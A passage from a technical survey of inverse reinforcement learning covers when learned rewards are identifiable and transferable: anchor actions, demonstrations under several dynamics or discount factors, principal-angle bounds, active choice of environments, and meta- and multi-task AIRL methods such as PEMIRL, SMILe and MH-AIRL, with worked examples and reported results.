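The poker results were more extreme. Against a standard agent trained on the game's actual payoffs, agents trained on AIRL's reward lost an average of 693 thousandths of a big blind (a fixed forced bet) per hand, while those trained on the hybrid reward won an average of 96. Professionals consider 50 a sizeable margin. The hybrid method did this without seeing the true rewards of the demonstrated hands, so the improvement came from its other changes. These were the loss that pulls the policy towards the expert's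 recorded actions, and random noise added to the learner's actions so that the discriminator still gets examples of bad play after the policy has become good.

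## Action-dependent rewards and demonstrations from several environments

A state-only reward cannot represent a demonstrator who cares how it acts. But if the reward may depend on the action, demonstrations in one environment determine it except for one number per state, the soft value v(s) in the formula of Cao and colleagues. Determining v therefore determines the reward. Economists usually determine v by assuming they know the reward of one action in every state. The alternative is to observe a demonstrator with the same reward in a second environment.

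### Fixing the reward of one action

Rawat and Rust call the action with the known reward a normalising or anchor action. Write a₀ for it. The log-probability of a₀ is its soft advantage, so

log π(a₀|s) = r(s,a₀) + γ Σ_s′ T(s′|s,a₀) v(s′) − v(s).

Only v is unknown, and there is one equation for each state. For γ below 1, the equations have exactly one solution, in which v(s) is the discounted sum of r(s,a₀) − log π(a₀|s) for an agent that starts in s and always takes a₀. The formula of Cao and colleagues then gives the reward of every other action. The environment need not satisfy the decomposability condition or any rank condition, and its transitions may be random.

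Suppose people can read or quit at each episode of a two-part serial. Quitting and finishing the serial both lead to an end state that they never leave, and an economist sets the rewards of quitting and of the end state to 0. Then log π(quit|s) = −v(s), so the economist can calculate the soft value of being at an episode from the probability of quitting there. If 20 per cent of people quit at the first episode and 10 per cent of those who reach the second quit there, the soft values are log 5 = 1.61 and log 10 = 2.30. With γ = 0.9, the reward for reading the second episode is log 0.9 + 2.30 = 2.20, and the reward for reading the first is log 0.8 + 1.61 − 0.9 × 2.30 = −0.69. Although the reward for reading the first episode is negative, 80 per cent of people read it because it leads to the second.

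Rawat and Rust call the assumption "far from innocuous", because a wrong anchor also fits the behaviour perfectly. Suppose the reader's true reward for quitting is −1, because of regret. The true rewards for reading are then −0.79 and 1.20, and they produce the same choices as the rewards learned with the wrong anchor. If the publisher cancels the second episode, so that the first leads straight to the end state, 55 per cent of readers will still read the first, but the learned rewards predict 33 per cent. The effect of a price rise is safer to predict, because the rise doesn't change the transitions and the two sets of rewards differ only by averaged shaping.

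The assumption is most credible when the reference action is to leave for good and the payoff from leaving does not depend on when the person leaves. It is much less credible for a robot. Even if the reference action is "do nothing", which seems the natural choice, a robot in a room with a charger still collects the room's reward. The assumption also cannot support a state-only reward, because all actions in a state would then share one reward, and setting it to 0 for one action in every state would make the whole reward 0.

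Lee, Sudhir and Wang (2026) added anchors to AIRL to study how people consume serialised fiction. In Rawat and Rust's description, the reward term g(s,a) is 0 for leaving the series and the shaping term h is 0 in the end state, so AIRL's score for leaving is −h(s). At the optimum, the score equals the log-probability of the action, so recorded exits determine h, and substituting h into the score for reading gives the reward for reading. The states include the chapter text, which neural networks process. In counterfactual simulations, free access to weak episodes kept high-paying readers in the series and could raise their later purchases, while paywalls earned more at the most engaging episodes.

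The econirl package implements the method as AIRL-Het, which also divides people into hidden groups with different rewards. The package's *Serialized-Content Example* uses two such groups, which differ in sensitivity to quality and price, and adds the option of waiting.

Anchored estimates depend heavily on the rarest choices. With 25 recorded exits at an episode, the standard error of h there is about 0.2, no matter how many readers continued. Anchors also don't remove the bias that arises in AIRL when its score uses one randomly sampled next state. GLADIUS, another anchored estimator in Rawat and Rust's survey, avoids that bias by training a separate neural network to estimate the expected value of the next state.

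### One reward under two dynamics

Now suppose that two soft-optimal demonstrators share the reward r(s,a) but act under different dynamics T₁ and T₂, with discount factors γ₁ and γ₂. Each policy gives its own expression for the reward, with its own unknown value function. Both expressions describe the same reward, so

log π₁(a|s) + v₁(s) − γ₁ Σ_s′ T₁(s′|s,a) v₁(s′) = log π₂(a|s) + v₂(s) − γ₂ Σ_s′ T₂(s′|s,a) v₂(s′).

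With n states and k actions, these are nk linear equations in 2n unknowns. Adding suitable constants to v₁ and v₂ always gives another solution. Cao and colleagues call the two environments value-distinguishing if

w₁(s) − γ₁ Σ_s′ T₁(s′|s,a) w₁(s′) = w₂(s) − γ₂ Σ_s′ T₂(s′|s,a) w₂(s′) for all s and a

is possible only when w₁ or w₂ is constant, in which case the other must be constant too. They prove that demonstrations in such a pair identify the reward up to a constant, even if it depends on the action. Each side of the equation is an averaged shaping term with its sign reversed. A change to the reward therefore stays hidden only if it is averaged shaping under both dynamics.

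*Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* turns this condition into a calculation. For each action a, let T₁ₐ and T₂ₐ be its transition matrices in the two environments, and write the block

[I − γ₁T₁ₐ, −(I − γ₂T₂ₐ)].

With two demonstrators, the demonstrations identify the reward up to a constant if and only if the matrix formed by stacking the blocks for all the actions has rank 2n − 1. With three demonstrators, the corresponding matrix must have rank 3n − 1.

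In the three-state example with an effort penalty of 1 on action a, adding a second environment makes it possible to recover both the action and state reward differences. Let x be the reward for a in state S minus the reward for b there, and let y be the reward in A minus the reward in B. The true values are x = −1 and y = 2. In the original environment, the log-odds of choosing a over b are x + 0.9y = 0.8. After the destinations are swapped, the log-odds of choosing b over a are −x + 0.9y = 2.8. Adding the equations gives y = 2, and subtracting them gives x = −1. The state-only learner estimated y as 0.89.

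The matrix for these two environments nevertheless has rank 4, and the test requires 5. The reward of S relative to A and B is again not determined. Adding a third environment, in which a leads to A and b leaves the agent in S, determines it. The matrix for all three environments has rank 8, as required.

Larger environments often meet the rank condition with only two demonstrators. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* reports that all 100 random draws with 18 states and 5 actions had the required rank of 35. The paper also tests a grid of 100 squares on which the agent sometimes slips to a random neighbouring square. Slip rates of 0.2 and 0.4 made the two environments different enough to recover an action-dependent reward up to a constant.

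The method assumes that both demonstrators have the same reward and are equally noisy. If the demonstrator in the swapped environment were twice as consistent, the log-odds there would be 5.6 instead of 2.8, and the equations would give y = 3.56 and x = −2.4. The assumption is more plausible with a single demonstrator whose environment changes over time, which the paper also proposes. With three or more actions, there are also more equations than unknowns, so a mismatch between demonstrators will usually show up as equations with no common solution.

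AIRL could use the same idea by sharing one reward term g(s,a) across the environments and giving each environment its own shaping term h. The score could then match both policies exactly if the dynamics were deterministic.

### Two discount factors

Changing how far ahead the demonstrator looks can also separate immediate reward from future value. Cao and colleagues tested this with 10 states, 5 actions and a randomly drawn reward. A reward fitted only to the policy for a discount factor of γ = 0.95 reproduced that policy almost perfectly but was wrong. When they added the policy for γ = 0.25, they recovered the true reward up to a constant, with errors about a tenth as large.

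A short calculation shows when this works. If the dynamics are the same in both cases, a hidden change to the reward requires

w₁ − γ₁Tₐw₁ = w₂ − γ₂Tₐw₂ for every action a.

Let u = γ₁w₁ − γ₂w₂. The equation becomes Tₐu = w₁ − w₂, so the expected value of u after one step cannot depend on the action. If only constant functions have this property, u is a constant c. Then w₁ − w₂ = c, and solving the two equations shows that w₁ and w₂ are constant. Conversely, any non-constant u with this property produces a hidden change.

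*Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* points out that this is the exact condition for identifying a state-only reward from one demonstrator. A second discount factor therefore removes the need to assume that the reward does not depend on actions, but the environment must still meet the same condition. The second discount factor does not help on the chequerboard or with the uncontrollable storm. The observer must also know both discount factors, although Rawat and Rust cite work by Yao and colleagues showing that experts with different planning horizons can reveal the discount factors along with the rewards.

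### Transfer without full identification

When the environment includes an exogenous variable such as the weather, no number of demonstrators is enough to identify the whole reward, but the learned reward may still transfer. If every reward that fits the first two demonstrators implies the same behaviour in a third environment, a demonstration there would add no information, and any of those rewards would train an optimal policy there. The paper proves that this happens exactly when adding the third environment raises the rank of the matrix by n.

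In one of the paper's experiments, an agent moves on a grid where the wind pushes it one square on top of its own move. There are 400 combinations of position and wind direction, and each demonstrator faces a different distribution of winds. Using five demonstrators brought no improvement over four. The learned reward still did not match the true one, but training on it under new wind distributions produced an optimal policy. The paper conjectures that the number of demonstrators needed depends on the number of wind directions.

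Another experiment models a firm that chooses how much to invest while its productivity fluctuates for reasons outside its control. Two environments with different volatility gave a matrix of rank 552, short of the required 799. Any reward that fit the demonstrations from both still transferred to a third environment, whose volatility was 15 times the higher of the first two. Under the added assumption that the reward is a weighted sum of three known accounting quantities (output, remaining capital and investment), the demonstrations identified it exactly, without the usual ambiguity about an added constant, because no weighted sum of these quantities equals a nonzero constant.

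On a grid whose edges wrap around, moving right and then up leads to the same square as moving up and then right, so the transition matrices of these moves commute. Another result in the paper implies that demonstrations under two discount factors then give a reward that is safe to use with any third discount factor, even though the black squares of a chequerboard still cannot be compared with the white ones.

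### How different the environments must be

A rank test gives a yes-or-no answer for policies that are known exactly, but Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024) show that passing it can mean little when the policies are estimated from finite data. Their example uses two environments. The first is the two-state environment described earlier, where only state 1 is rewarded and actions have no effect. In the second, the next state is state 0 with probability 0.25, or 0.25 + β after action 0 in state 0. The pair passes the rank test for every β above 0, however small.

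With β = 0.01, the second demonstrator chooses action 1 in state 0 about 50.2 per cent of the time. If the reward had the opposite sign, the figure would be 49.8 per cent. An observer would need about 50,000 recorded choices to separate these by two standard errors. The two rewards lead to very different behaviour, however, if the agent can choose whether to leave state 0 and state 1 has no exit. An agent trained on the true reward moves to state 1 on 79 per cent of its turns in state 0, and one trained on the reversed reward does so on 4 per cent. The loss in true return, including entropy, is 4.81. (The published formula for this target environment names the wrong starting state. The published loss belongs to the version described here.)

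Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour replace the rank test with principal angles. Under given dynamics, the reward changes that don't affect behaviour form a linear subspace of all the averaged shaping terms. The first principal angle between two subspaces is the smallest angle between a direction in one and a direction in the other. Each later angle is the smallest between directions perpendicular to those already used. The first angle is always 0 because both subspaces contain the constants. The rank test checks only whether the second angle is above 0. In their example, the second angle is 0.37 degrees when β = 0.01 and 36 degrees when β = 0.75, the largest value possible.

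Let θ be the angle, and suppose that the error in the learned reward lies within a distance η of the hidden subspace in each environment. Apart from a constant, the whole error is then at most η/sin(θ/2). This bound is 1.4η at 90 degrees, 11η at 10 degrees and about 310η at 0.37 degrees. For small errors, the loss in return grows roughly with the square of the reward error, so halving a small angle can quadruple the loss. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that a reward learned from two experts transfers to all dynamics, within a chosen tolerance, if the experts' environments are different enough and both experts are close enough to optimal under the learned reward.

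Their guarantee for a single expert requires the source and target environments to be similar. When every principal angle between the source and target subspaces is small, a shaping error from the source is nearly a shaping error in the target too. If the error has size B and the largest angle is θ, at most B sin θ of it can affect behaviour in the target. More demonstrations in the source do not reduce this part, so the guarantee covers only small changes in the dynamics and needs a bound on the size of rewards.

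### Choosing where to demonstrate

Changing an environment can be much cheaper than paying a skilled operator for each demonstration. Villin and colleagues therefore let the learner choose an environment from a fixed list for each new batch of demonstrations. They assume the reward is a weighted sum of known features and the expert is soft-optimal with a known noise level.

After each batch, the learner refits the weights using the likelihood objective of maximum causal entropy inverse reinforcement learning. The curvature of this objective measures how much the expert's behaviour would respond to a small change in the weights. It is zero for changes that amount to shaping and for changes to rewards in states the expert cannot reach. The curvature summed over all batches shows which combinations of weights the data determine.

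The method has two phases.

1. In the warm-up, the learner cycles through the environments until its estimate is reliable enough to compare them.
2. In the active phase, it computes for each environment the largest ratio of that environment's curvature to the accumulated curvature in any direction. It requests the next batch where this ratio is highest.

Villin and colleagues prove that, after the warm-up, the loss in return in an environment is at most this ratio times a factor shared by all environments. The learner therefore collects demonstrations where this bound is largest.

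Suppose the list contains ten copies of the original three-state environment and one with the destinations swapped. Cycling through them gives the swapped one an eleventh of the demonstrations. The active rule gives it half, because demonstrations in any of the ten copies carry the same information. Leaving aside the warm-up, cycling would need 5.5 times as many demonstrations as the active rule to reach the same bound on the worst loss. If the list held only one environment of each type, the active rule would need no fewer demonstrations than cycling.

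After n rounds, the guaranteed worst loss over the list falls in proportion to 1/n, apart from logarithmic factors, regardless of how many environments the list contains. The proof requires a warm-up whose length grows in proportion to the number of environments, and the information the warm-up must collect grows with the fourth power of the length of a demonstration. In experiments, a much shorter warm-up was enough. The active method learned equally transferable rewards from up to five times fewer demonstrations than the baselines, which included imitation learning and an earlier method that designs new environments. Its rewards also generalised best to dynamics outside the list. For those dynamics, the guarantee includes an error that more demonstrations cannot remove, since the new environment may depend on a part of the reward that none of the listed environments reveals.

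### The price of each route

| Route | Assumption about the reward | What the environments must provide | Can demonstrations refute the assumption? |
|---|---|---|---|
| State-only reward | All actions in a state have the same reward | Actions that lead to sufficiently different places | Usually |
| Reference action | One action's reward is known in every state | Nothing | No |
| Two discount factors | Same reward under both | The same as for a state-only reward | Usually, with three or more actions |
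| Several dynamics | Same reward in all of them | Dynamics that differ enough | Usually, with three or more actions |

The reference action needs the least data but makes the riskiest assumptions. It can even assign a reward to the uncontrollable storm, but only because the modeller supplied that information. It is useless in the three-state example because A and B each have only one action, whose reward the modeller would have to know in advance.

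Wrongly assuming that the reward depends only on the state causes an error that more data cannot remove, though a long enough record will often expose it. Using demonstrations from environments with different dynamics avoids both this assumption and the assumption that one action's reward is known in every state, but it requires more demonstrations and control over the environment. An economist with purchase records can rarely rerun a market under new rules, but can often treat customers' leaving as the action with a known reward. A robotics laboratory can usually change the friction of a table in minutes, but it usually has no action whose reward it knows in every state.

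## Rewards conditioned on a task: meta-learning and multi-task versions

Demonstrations from several environments are useful when the demonstrator has the same aim in all of them, but many datasets instead record behaviour with many aims in one environment. A laboratory may have thousands of recordings of people steering a robot arm, each towards a different target, without labels for the targets. Someone who wants the arm to reach a new target may be able to give only one or two demonstrations, far too few to train AIRL from scratch.

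Pooling demonstrations from different tasks and learning one reward does not work. In the three-state example, suppose half the demonstrations come from the usual task, where state A is worth 1 and state B is worth −1, and half from a second task with these values swapped. The demonstrators go to A 86 per cent of the time in the first task and 14 per cent in the second. The pooled choices split evenly, and a state-only reward can fit them only by making A and B equal. Meta-learning instead uses the old tasks to learn how such tasks vary, so that a few demonstrations are enough to identify a new one.

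### A code for each task

*Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Context Variables* (Yu, Yu and colleagues, 2019) introduced PEMIRL, which extends AIRL with a context variable m, a short list of numbers that encodes the task. In a maze, m might represent the goal's position. The true reward depends on m, but the states, actions, starting distribution and dynamics are the same for every task. The demonstrations have no task labels, and the learner is not given the frequency of each task.

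PEMIRL has an inference network q(m|τ), which takes a whole trajectory τ and outputs a probability distribution over codes. The policy π(a|s,m) and both parts of AIRL's score receive the code as an extra input:

f(s,s′,m) = g(s,m) + γh(s′,m) − h(s,m)

D = exp f / (exp f + π(a|s,m)).

For any fixed code, this is ordinary AIRL with a state-only reward term.

### Making the reward depend on the code

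The learned reward may not depend on the task code, even though it receives the code as an input. If the inference network assigns codes at random, the demonstrations that share a code are a random sample from all the tasks. A reward that doesn't depend on the code then fits them as well as any other, and training can converge to a reward averaged over the tasks.

To prevent this, Yu and colleagues add the mutual information between the code and the trajectories that the learned reward produces,

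I(m;τ) = E[log p(m|τ) − log p(m)].

This is zero if the trajectories are the same whatever the code, and it grows as the code becomes easier to recover from the behaviour. The true posterior p(m|τ) is unknown, so the inference network's estimate q(m|τ) takes its place. The term log p(m) does not depend on the networks and drops out. PEMIRL therefore maximises

−E_m[KL(p_E(τ|m) ‖ p_θ(τ|m))] + E[log q(m|τ)],

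where p_E is the distribution of demonstrated trajectories and p_θ is the distribution implied by the learned reward. The first term is the likelihood objective behind AIRL, applied to one code at a time.

In the two-task version of the three-state example, if each trajectory contains a single choice and the reward doesn't depend on the code, the inference network can do no better than chance, and the second term is log 0.5 = −0.69. With the true rewards, the term is −0.41, and it approaches 0 as trajectories get longer. For a given code, the gradient of this term raises the reward along trajectories from which the network recovers the code easily and lowers it along the others. If going to A is typical of the first code, the reward for A rises under that code.

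The same mechanism can exaggerate the differences between tasks, because more extreme behaviour is easier to tell apart. Suppose the codes of the demonstrations are known and each demonstration again contains one choice. If the mutual information term has full weight, as in the derivation, the objective is highest when the learner picks its preferred state 97 per cent of the time instead of 86, and the learned difference between A and B is 3.7 instead of 2. Yu and colleagues used a weight of 0.1 in all their experiments, which reduces these figures to 88 per cent and 2.2. Longer demonstrations also reduce the distortion, because the likelihood term grows with their length, while the mutual information cannot exceed 0.69 when there are two equally common codes.

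### One round of training

Each round of PEMIRL has seven steps.

1. Draw two batches of unlabelled demonstrations.
2. Use the inference network to sample a code for each demonstration in the first batch.
3. Run the policy with each of these codes, keeping the code fixed for the whole trajectory.
4. Update the inference network so that it recovers the codes from the policy's trajectories more accurately.
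5. Update the score to increase the same quantity.
6. Infer codes for the second batch, and train the discriminator to tell these demonstrations from the policy's trajectories.
7. Improve the policy by TRPO.

Steps 4 and 5 need trajectories from the distribution that the current reward implies. Yu and colleagues prove that the policy generates such trajectories if the dynamics are deterministic and the policy is optimal for the signal log D − log(1 − D). The printed algorithm trains the policy on log D alone, a case the proof does not cover.

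Yu and colleagues initialise the inference network from a simpler method that infers a code and then clones the demonstrated actions, so the codes already carry some information about the task when adversarial training begins. At test time, the user gives the network one demonstration of a new task, holds the returned code fixed, and trains a policy on the reward for that code.

### Imitation and transfer scores

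Yu and colleagues tested PEMIRL on four simulated robots: a point mass that navigates a maze to a goal, an ant that walks forwards or backwards, an arm that sweeps an object to a target, and an arm that pushes a mug to a target. All but the ant had 100 training goals and 30 test goals. The ant had only two tasks, so its test measures whether the method can recognise a direction, which is much easier than generalising to a new goal.

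The baselines were AIRL trained on the pooled demonstrations, the cloning method just mentioned (Meta-IL), and Meta-InfoGAIL, which adds a GAIL discriminator to Meta-IL. The table gives average true returns after one demonstration of each test task, with the dynamics unchanged.

| Method | Maze | Ant | Sweeper | Pusher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled AIRL | −18.15 | 127.6 | −152.8 | −51.56 |
| Meta-IL | −6.68 | 218.5 | −89.0 | −28.13 |
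| Meta-InfoGAIL | −7.66 | 871.9 | −87.1 | −27.56 |
| PEMIRL | −7.37 | 846.2 | −74.2 | −27.16 |
| Expert | −5.21 | 968.8 | −50.9 | −23.36 |

PEMIRL imitates about as well as Meta-InfoGAIL, so the argument for learning a reward depends on transfer. Yu and colleagues tested transfer with the two changes from the original AIRL experiments. They showed the learner a demonstration, then moved the barrier in the maze or disabled the ant's front legs, and trained a new policy on the inferred reward.

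| What carries over | Shifted maze | Disabled ant |
|---|---|---|
| PEMIRL policy, not retrained | −28.93 | −46.8 |
| Pooled AIRL reward | −29.07 | −76.2 |
| Meta-InfoGAIL discriminator as reward | −29.72 | −38.7 |
| PEMIRL reward | −9.04 | 152.6 |
| Expert | −5.37 | 331.2 |

Only the PEMIRL reward still works after the change. Retraining on it closes 84 per cent of the gap between the old policy and the expert in the maze and 53 per cent for the ant. The single-task rewards of Fu and colleagues closed 98 and 51 per cent, so inferring the task from one demonstration seems to reduce performance in the maze but make little difference for the ant, where only a direction has to be inferred. Retraining in the maze took 5.4 million steps, compared with 4 million on the true reward. The paper does not compare PEMIRL with AIRL trained on the new task alone, which would have shown how many demonstrations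 the old tasks save.

In further runs on the shifted maze, removing the mutual-information term lowered PEMIRL's score from −14.13 to −39.24, which is worse than not retraining. A code of one number scored best (−10.58), ahead of three (−14.13) and five (−15.41), although the PEMIRL paper gives three as the true number. With random motion of about 1 cm per step in a maze of 60 by 100 cm, PEMIRL scored −17.39 and Meta-IL −30.58. This noise is mild, so the bias described earlier for random transitions should be small here.

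### The recovery theorem, one task at a time

For a fixed code, the proof for deterministic dynamics goes through unchanged. If the true reward of each task is state-only, the environment satisfies the decomposability condition and the score for that code equals the soft advantage, then

g(s,m) = r(s,m) + (1 − γ)k(m) and h(s,m) = V*(s,m) + k(m).

The unknown constant k can now differ between tasks, so their rewards are not on a common scale. This means we can't use them to decide which of two tasks is more worth doing.

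The theorem also requires every demonstration with a given code to come from the same reward. One demonstration may not be enough to ensure this. In the two-task example, a single observed choice points to the wrong task 14 per cent of the time, and a majority of five choices does so 2 per cent of the time. When the inference is wrong, the new policy pursues the opposite goal. Some differences between tasks never appear in the source environment. Suppose half of the maze tasks penalize using the right-hand passage, but the barrier blocks this passage while the demonstrations are recorded. Demonstrations of both kinds of task then look alike and get the same code, and the difference matters only once the barrier moves.

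The theorem's hardest premise to meet is coverage, which requires the demonstrations *for each code* to include every possible transition. A demonstration of walking to one goal covers only a small part of the maze, so PEMIRL has to fill in the rest from other tasks, relying on the network to learn how the reward changes with the state and the code together. Its transfer scores suggest that this worked for goals in a maze, but the theorem gives no reason to expect it to work in general.

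### Pooling coverage across tasks

Tran, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Multi-Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, state what such pooling requires. They consider many people who act in the same environment with different rewards, such as the users of a recommendation service, and they know whose behaviour each record shows. Their main assumption is that a few shared patterns explain everyone's choices. For each person i, the log-odds of action a against a reference action are

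Θ_i(s,a) = W_i1 φ_1(s,a) + … + W_ik φ_k(s,a),

where the k functions φ are common to all and the weights W_i belong to the person. With k = 1, suppose other people's log-odds in state 2 are always twice their log-odds in state 1. A person whose log-odds are 0.5 in state 1 must then have log-odds of 1 in state 2, even if he has never been there.

With more patterns, it matters who visits each state. If everyone who reaches state 2 has the same mixture of tastes, we can learn the effect of that mixture from their choices, but not the effect of each taste. Tran and colleagues measure this with a coverage constant, which is positive when every error that the shared patterns allow would show up in the pooled data. Their bound on the error of the log-odds is inversely proportional to this constant and, roughly, to the square root of the number of observations. From this they derive a bound on the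 loss in return when each person re-optimises under known new dynamics.

The log-odds alone leave one number per state undetermined, as they do for a single demonstrator. Tran and colleagues fix this number by assuming that a weighted average of each state's rewards over actions is known and is the same for every person. Knowing the reward of one reference action is a special case of this assumption and has the same drawbacks. The assumption cannot be refuted by observed behaviour, and it rules out learning a state-only reward.

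In three simulated domains with 128 tasks, rewards learned by pooling tasks were tested in states that the person had never visited but others had. Their correlations with the true rewards were 0.88 for highway driving, 0.53 for navigation between rooms and 0.78 for recommendations. A method that uses the same reward calculation but fits each task separately scored 0.74, 0.39 and 0.18. In the recommendation domain, each user's favourite genre was then made harder to find and new policies were trained. For every extra 10 per cent of time that a new policy spent in states unfamiliar to the user, two single-task methods lost about 17 percentage points of return, while the pooled method showed no significant loss.

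These experiments use a shortcut that the theorem does not cover. It skips a normalising step for each person, so the most computationally intensive calculation runs k times instead of once per person. Tran and colleagues found that the shortcut had little or no effect on the rewards. They did not run PEMIRL for comparison because it needs a simulator during training, while their method works from fixed records.

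### When the code also describes the dynamics

PEMIRL and the method of Tran and colleagues assume that all demonstrations share the same dynamics, whereas *SMILe* (Seyed Ghasemipour, Gu and Zemel, 2019) also allows the dynamics to vary. The context is a small set of demonstrations, which an encoder turns into a code that the policy has to use. The encoder is trained through the discriminator, and the demonstrations must be grouped by task. Because the context and the demonstrated steps come from the same task, the discriminator can detect a policy that behaves the same way in every context, so SMILe needs no mutual-information term.

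The discriminator in SMILe receives the state, action and code but no description of the environment. The SMILe paper acknowledges that this could be a handicap when tasks differ in their dynamics, and relies on the demonstrations to convey the difference. It tests the method on a walking robot with randomised physical properties, using 50 versions for training and 25 for testing. On a scale where 0 is the performance of a policy trained only on the standard robot and 1 is that of an expert trained on each version, SMILe scored 0.71 after one demonstration and behavioural cloning with the same encoder scored −0.40. When tasks differed in the target speed of a running robot, between 0 and 3, SMILe's average error was 0.18 with four training demonstrations per task, compared with 0.93 for cloning.

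So a code can carry enough about the dynamics for good imitation, but the reward may still not be usable. Suppose the demonstrator has one of two goals, A or B, and acts in one of two layouts of the three-state environment, the original or the swapped one. It prefers action a when it wants A in the original layout or B in the swapped one, and action b in the other two cases. A policy can imitate all four combinations using a code that records only which action the demonstrator prefers. But each value of this code mixes both goals, so the reward that explains it is a reward for choosing an action, which will mislead an agent in the next layout.

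A code with four values avoids the mixing, so a state-only g can be correct for each value. But nothing ties the reward for "wants A, original layout" to the reward for "wants A, swapped layout", so the learner can't use the agreement between layouts to help identify an action-dependent reward. To use it, the reward term would have to receive a code for the goal alone, while the shaping term and the policy received codes for both the goal and the layout. None of the methods described here separates the codes this way.

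SMILe does not produce a reward that can be transferred. Its discriminator is an ordinary classifier that does not include the policy's probability, so it ends up uninformative, like GAIL's. Seyed Ghasemipour and colleagues say such methods are more accurately called imitation learning, and they evaluated only policies.

Lin, Chen and colleagues (2025) met the same problem in chemical engineering. In *Multi-Mode Process Control Using Multi-Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, they applied the PEMIRL objective and training steps to plants that run in several modes. Their derivation gives every mode the same transition rule, but in their first case study, a bioreactor, the modes differ only in a constant of the reaction equations, which is 0.5 in one mode and 0.7 in the other. In both modes, the true reward is the final concentration of product minus a small penalty for changing the controls.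 A correct reward would therefore not depend on the code, but the mutual-information term pushes the learned reward to depend on it.

The agent trained on 2,112 mixed trajectories reproduced the experts' behaviour in both modes. Lin and colleagues take this as evidence that it also recovered the reward, but matching behaviour in the source modes is weak evidence for that. No state-only reward could equal the true reward here, because the true reward also depends on the time and the previous action, and the recorded state contains only two concentrations. In their second case, the modes are two target temperatures for one reactor, which fits PEMIRL's assumptions much better.

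### Adapting the weights

A learner can also adapt to a new task by adjusting all of its weights instead of inferring a code. Wang, Li and Chan (2021), in *Meta-Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Decision-making Tasks*, combined AIRL with Reptile, a meta-learning algorithm that searches for good starting weights for all the tasks to share. In each round, the method trains a separate copy of the starting weights on each task with AIRL, then moves the starting weights part of the way towards the average of the results. For example, if a discriminator weight starts at 0 and ends at 1 in one task and 3 in another, a step of one half moves its starting value to 1.

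Wang and colleagues applied the method to lane changes in simulated traffic, where the agent chooses which gap to enter and when to move. They trained on 3,000 demonstrations each of conservative and neutral driving, then adapted to aggressive driving with between 5 and 50 demonstrations and ten rounds of updates. This is a demanding test because aggressive driving does not lie between the two training styles. About ten demonstrations were enough for reliable lane changes. The adapted model's distribution of top speeds differed from the expert's by 0.08, compared with 0.18 for a model trained on both styles together and then fine-tuned, and 0.27 for AIRL trained from scratch. For maximum acceleration, the differences were 0.32, 0.48 and 0.83, in the same order.

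These measurements all evaluate the policy. The score is an unrestricted f(s,a) with no shaping term, so the learned reward is as tied to the old dynamics as in single-task AIRL. Adapting to a new task also requires new driving in the simulator, whereas PEMIRL gets its reward for a new task from one pass through the inference network.

### A shared reward and individual preferences

Demonstrators may also share a task and differ in style. Tennis players all want to win the point, but some rush to the net and others stay back. Chen, Paleja and colleagues (2020), in *Joint Goal and Strategy Inference across Heterogeneous Demonstrators via Reward Network Distillation*, write the reward of strategy i as

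R_i(s,a) = R_0(s,a) + α_i R̃_i(s,a),

where R_0 is the task reward common to all and R̃_i is a preference specific to the strategy. Each strategy has its own policy and discriminator, and every discriminator helps to train R_0. The method requires a label on each demonstration to say which strategy it shows.

Behaviour does not determine how to divide the total reward between the task reward R_0 and the individual terms. If we add 1 to R_0 for some action and subtract 1 from every individual term, the totals stay the same. Chen, Paleja and colleagues settle the division by penalising the size of the individual terms. For fixed totals, the penalty as printed is smallest when R_0 is the median of the strategies' rewards, weighted by how often each strategy visits the state and action. A habit that most demonstrators share therefore counts as part of the task. For example, if three of five equally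 frequent strategies give leaning left a reward of 1 and the other two give it 0, the task reward for leaning left is 1.

The separation worked well on two simulated robots with episodes of fixed length. On a pendulum with 20 strategies, the learned task reward had a correlation of 0.998 with the true one over trajectories of varying quality, compared with 0.51 for a single AIRL reward. On a hopping robot with two strategies, the correlations were 0.943 for the task reward and 0.89 for AIRL. The preference terms for the pendulum had an average correlation of 0.78 with the true preferences, compared with 0.64 for AIRL trained on each strategy alone. In a further test, ten people guided a robot arm through three table-tennis strokes. After 30 minutes of training per stroke, the robot hit 83 per cent of the balls, and with its best stroke it returned 90 per cent. The task reward averaged 1.48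 on successful returns and 1.28 on the same recordings edited to show misses.

A high correlation in the source environment does not show whether the reward would hold up under new dynamics. The rewards here also depend on the action, and there is no shaping term to absorb future value. Separating out personal style removes one source of error from R_0 but does not resolve the shaping ambiguity.

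*Multi Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Common Sense Reward* (2024) takes each task's reward as known and learns a common-sense reward that applies to all the tasks. Each training step adds one task's known reward to the learned term, and the discriminators for all the tasks share that term's weights, so a spurious feature of one task can't explain the demonstrations of the others. In the experiments, variety among the training tasks was important for learning a common-sense reward that transfers.

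### Tasks made of shared skills

A single code for the whole task gives little help with long tasks that have several stages. *Multi-task Hierarchical Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Tamboli and colleagues, 2023) adds a second code for the skill in use at each step. Its method, MH-AIRL, has a high-level policy that picks the next skill from the state, the previous skill and the task code, and a low-level policy that picks the action for that skill. The discriminator evaluates the choice of skill and the action together. One information term links trajectories to the task code, as in PEMIRL, and another links each skill code to the trajectory up to that point. The demonstrations don't need task or skill labels, because the method alternates between inferring their codes and updating the networks.

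The tests included a simulated kitchen where each task was a sequence of four operations, such as opening the microwave and moving the kettle, with 24 possible combinations. At test time the agent was given the task code rather than having to infer it from a demonstration. MH-AIRL scored 353 out of 400 in the kitchen. It scored 84 without the task code and 212 with GAIL in place of AIRL. It also outperformed PEMIRL and SMILe on all four sets of tasks, by the widest margins in the kitchen and on an ant that had to reach its goal through intermediate points. In one set, the tasks differed only in the mass of a walking robot, so the task code described only the dynamics.

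The learned reward in MH-AIRL depends on the action and on the current and previous skills, so the recovery theorem does not cover it. Chen, Tamboli and colleagues did not retrain on this reward in a changed environment, but they did transfer the skills. From demonstrations of a point mass moving to 100 goals, MH-AIRL found four skills, one for each direction of travel. A new agent that started with these skills learned to reach distant goals in two unfamiliar mazes much faster than agents without them, even though the mazes gave a reward only on arrival. *Learning Multi-Task Transferable Rewards via Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) also uses a hierarchical policy, but aims to learn a reward that can be reused in a changed environment. It extends the empowerment idea of Qureshi and colleagues to sub-tasks and reports quick adaptation to changed dynamics.

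## Several agents and temporally extended skills

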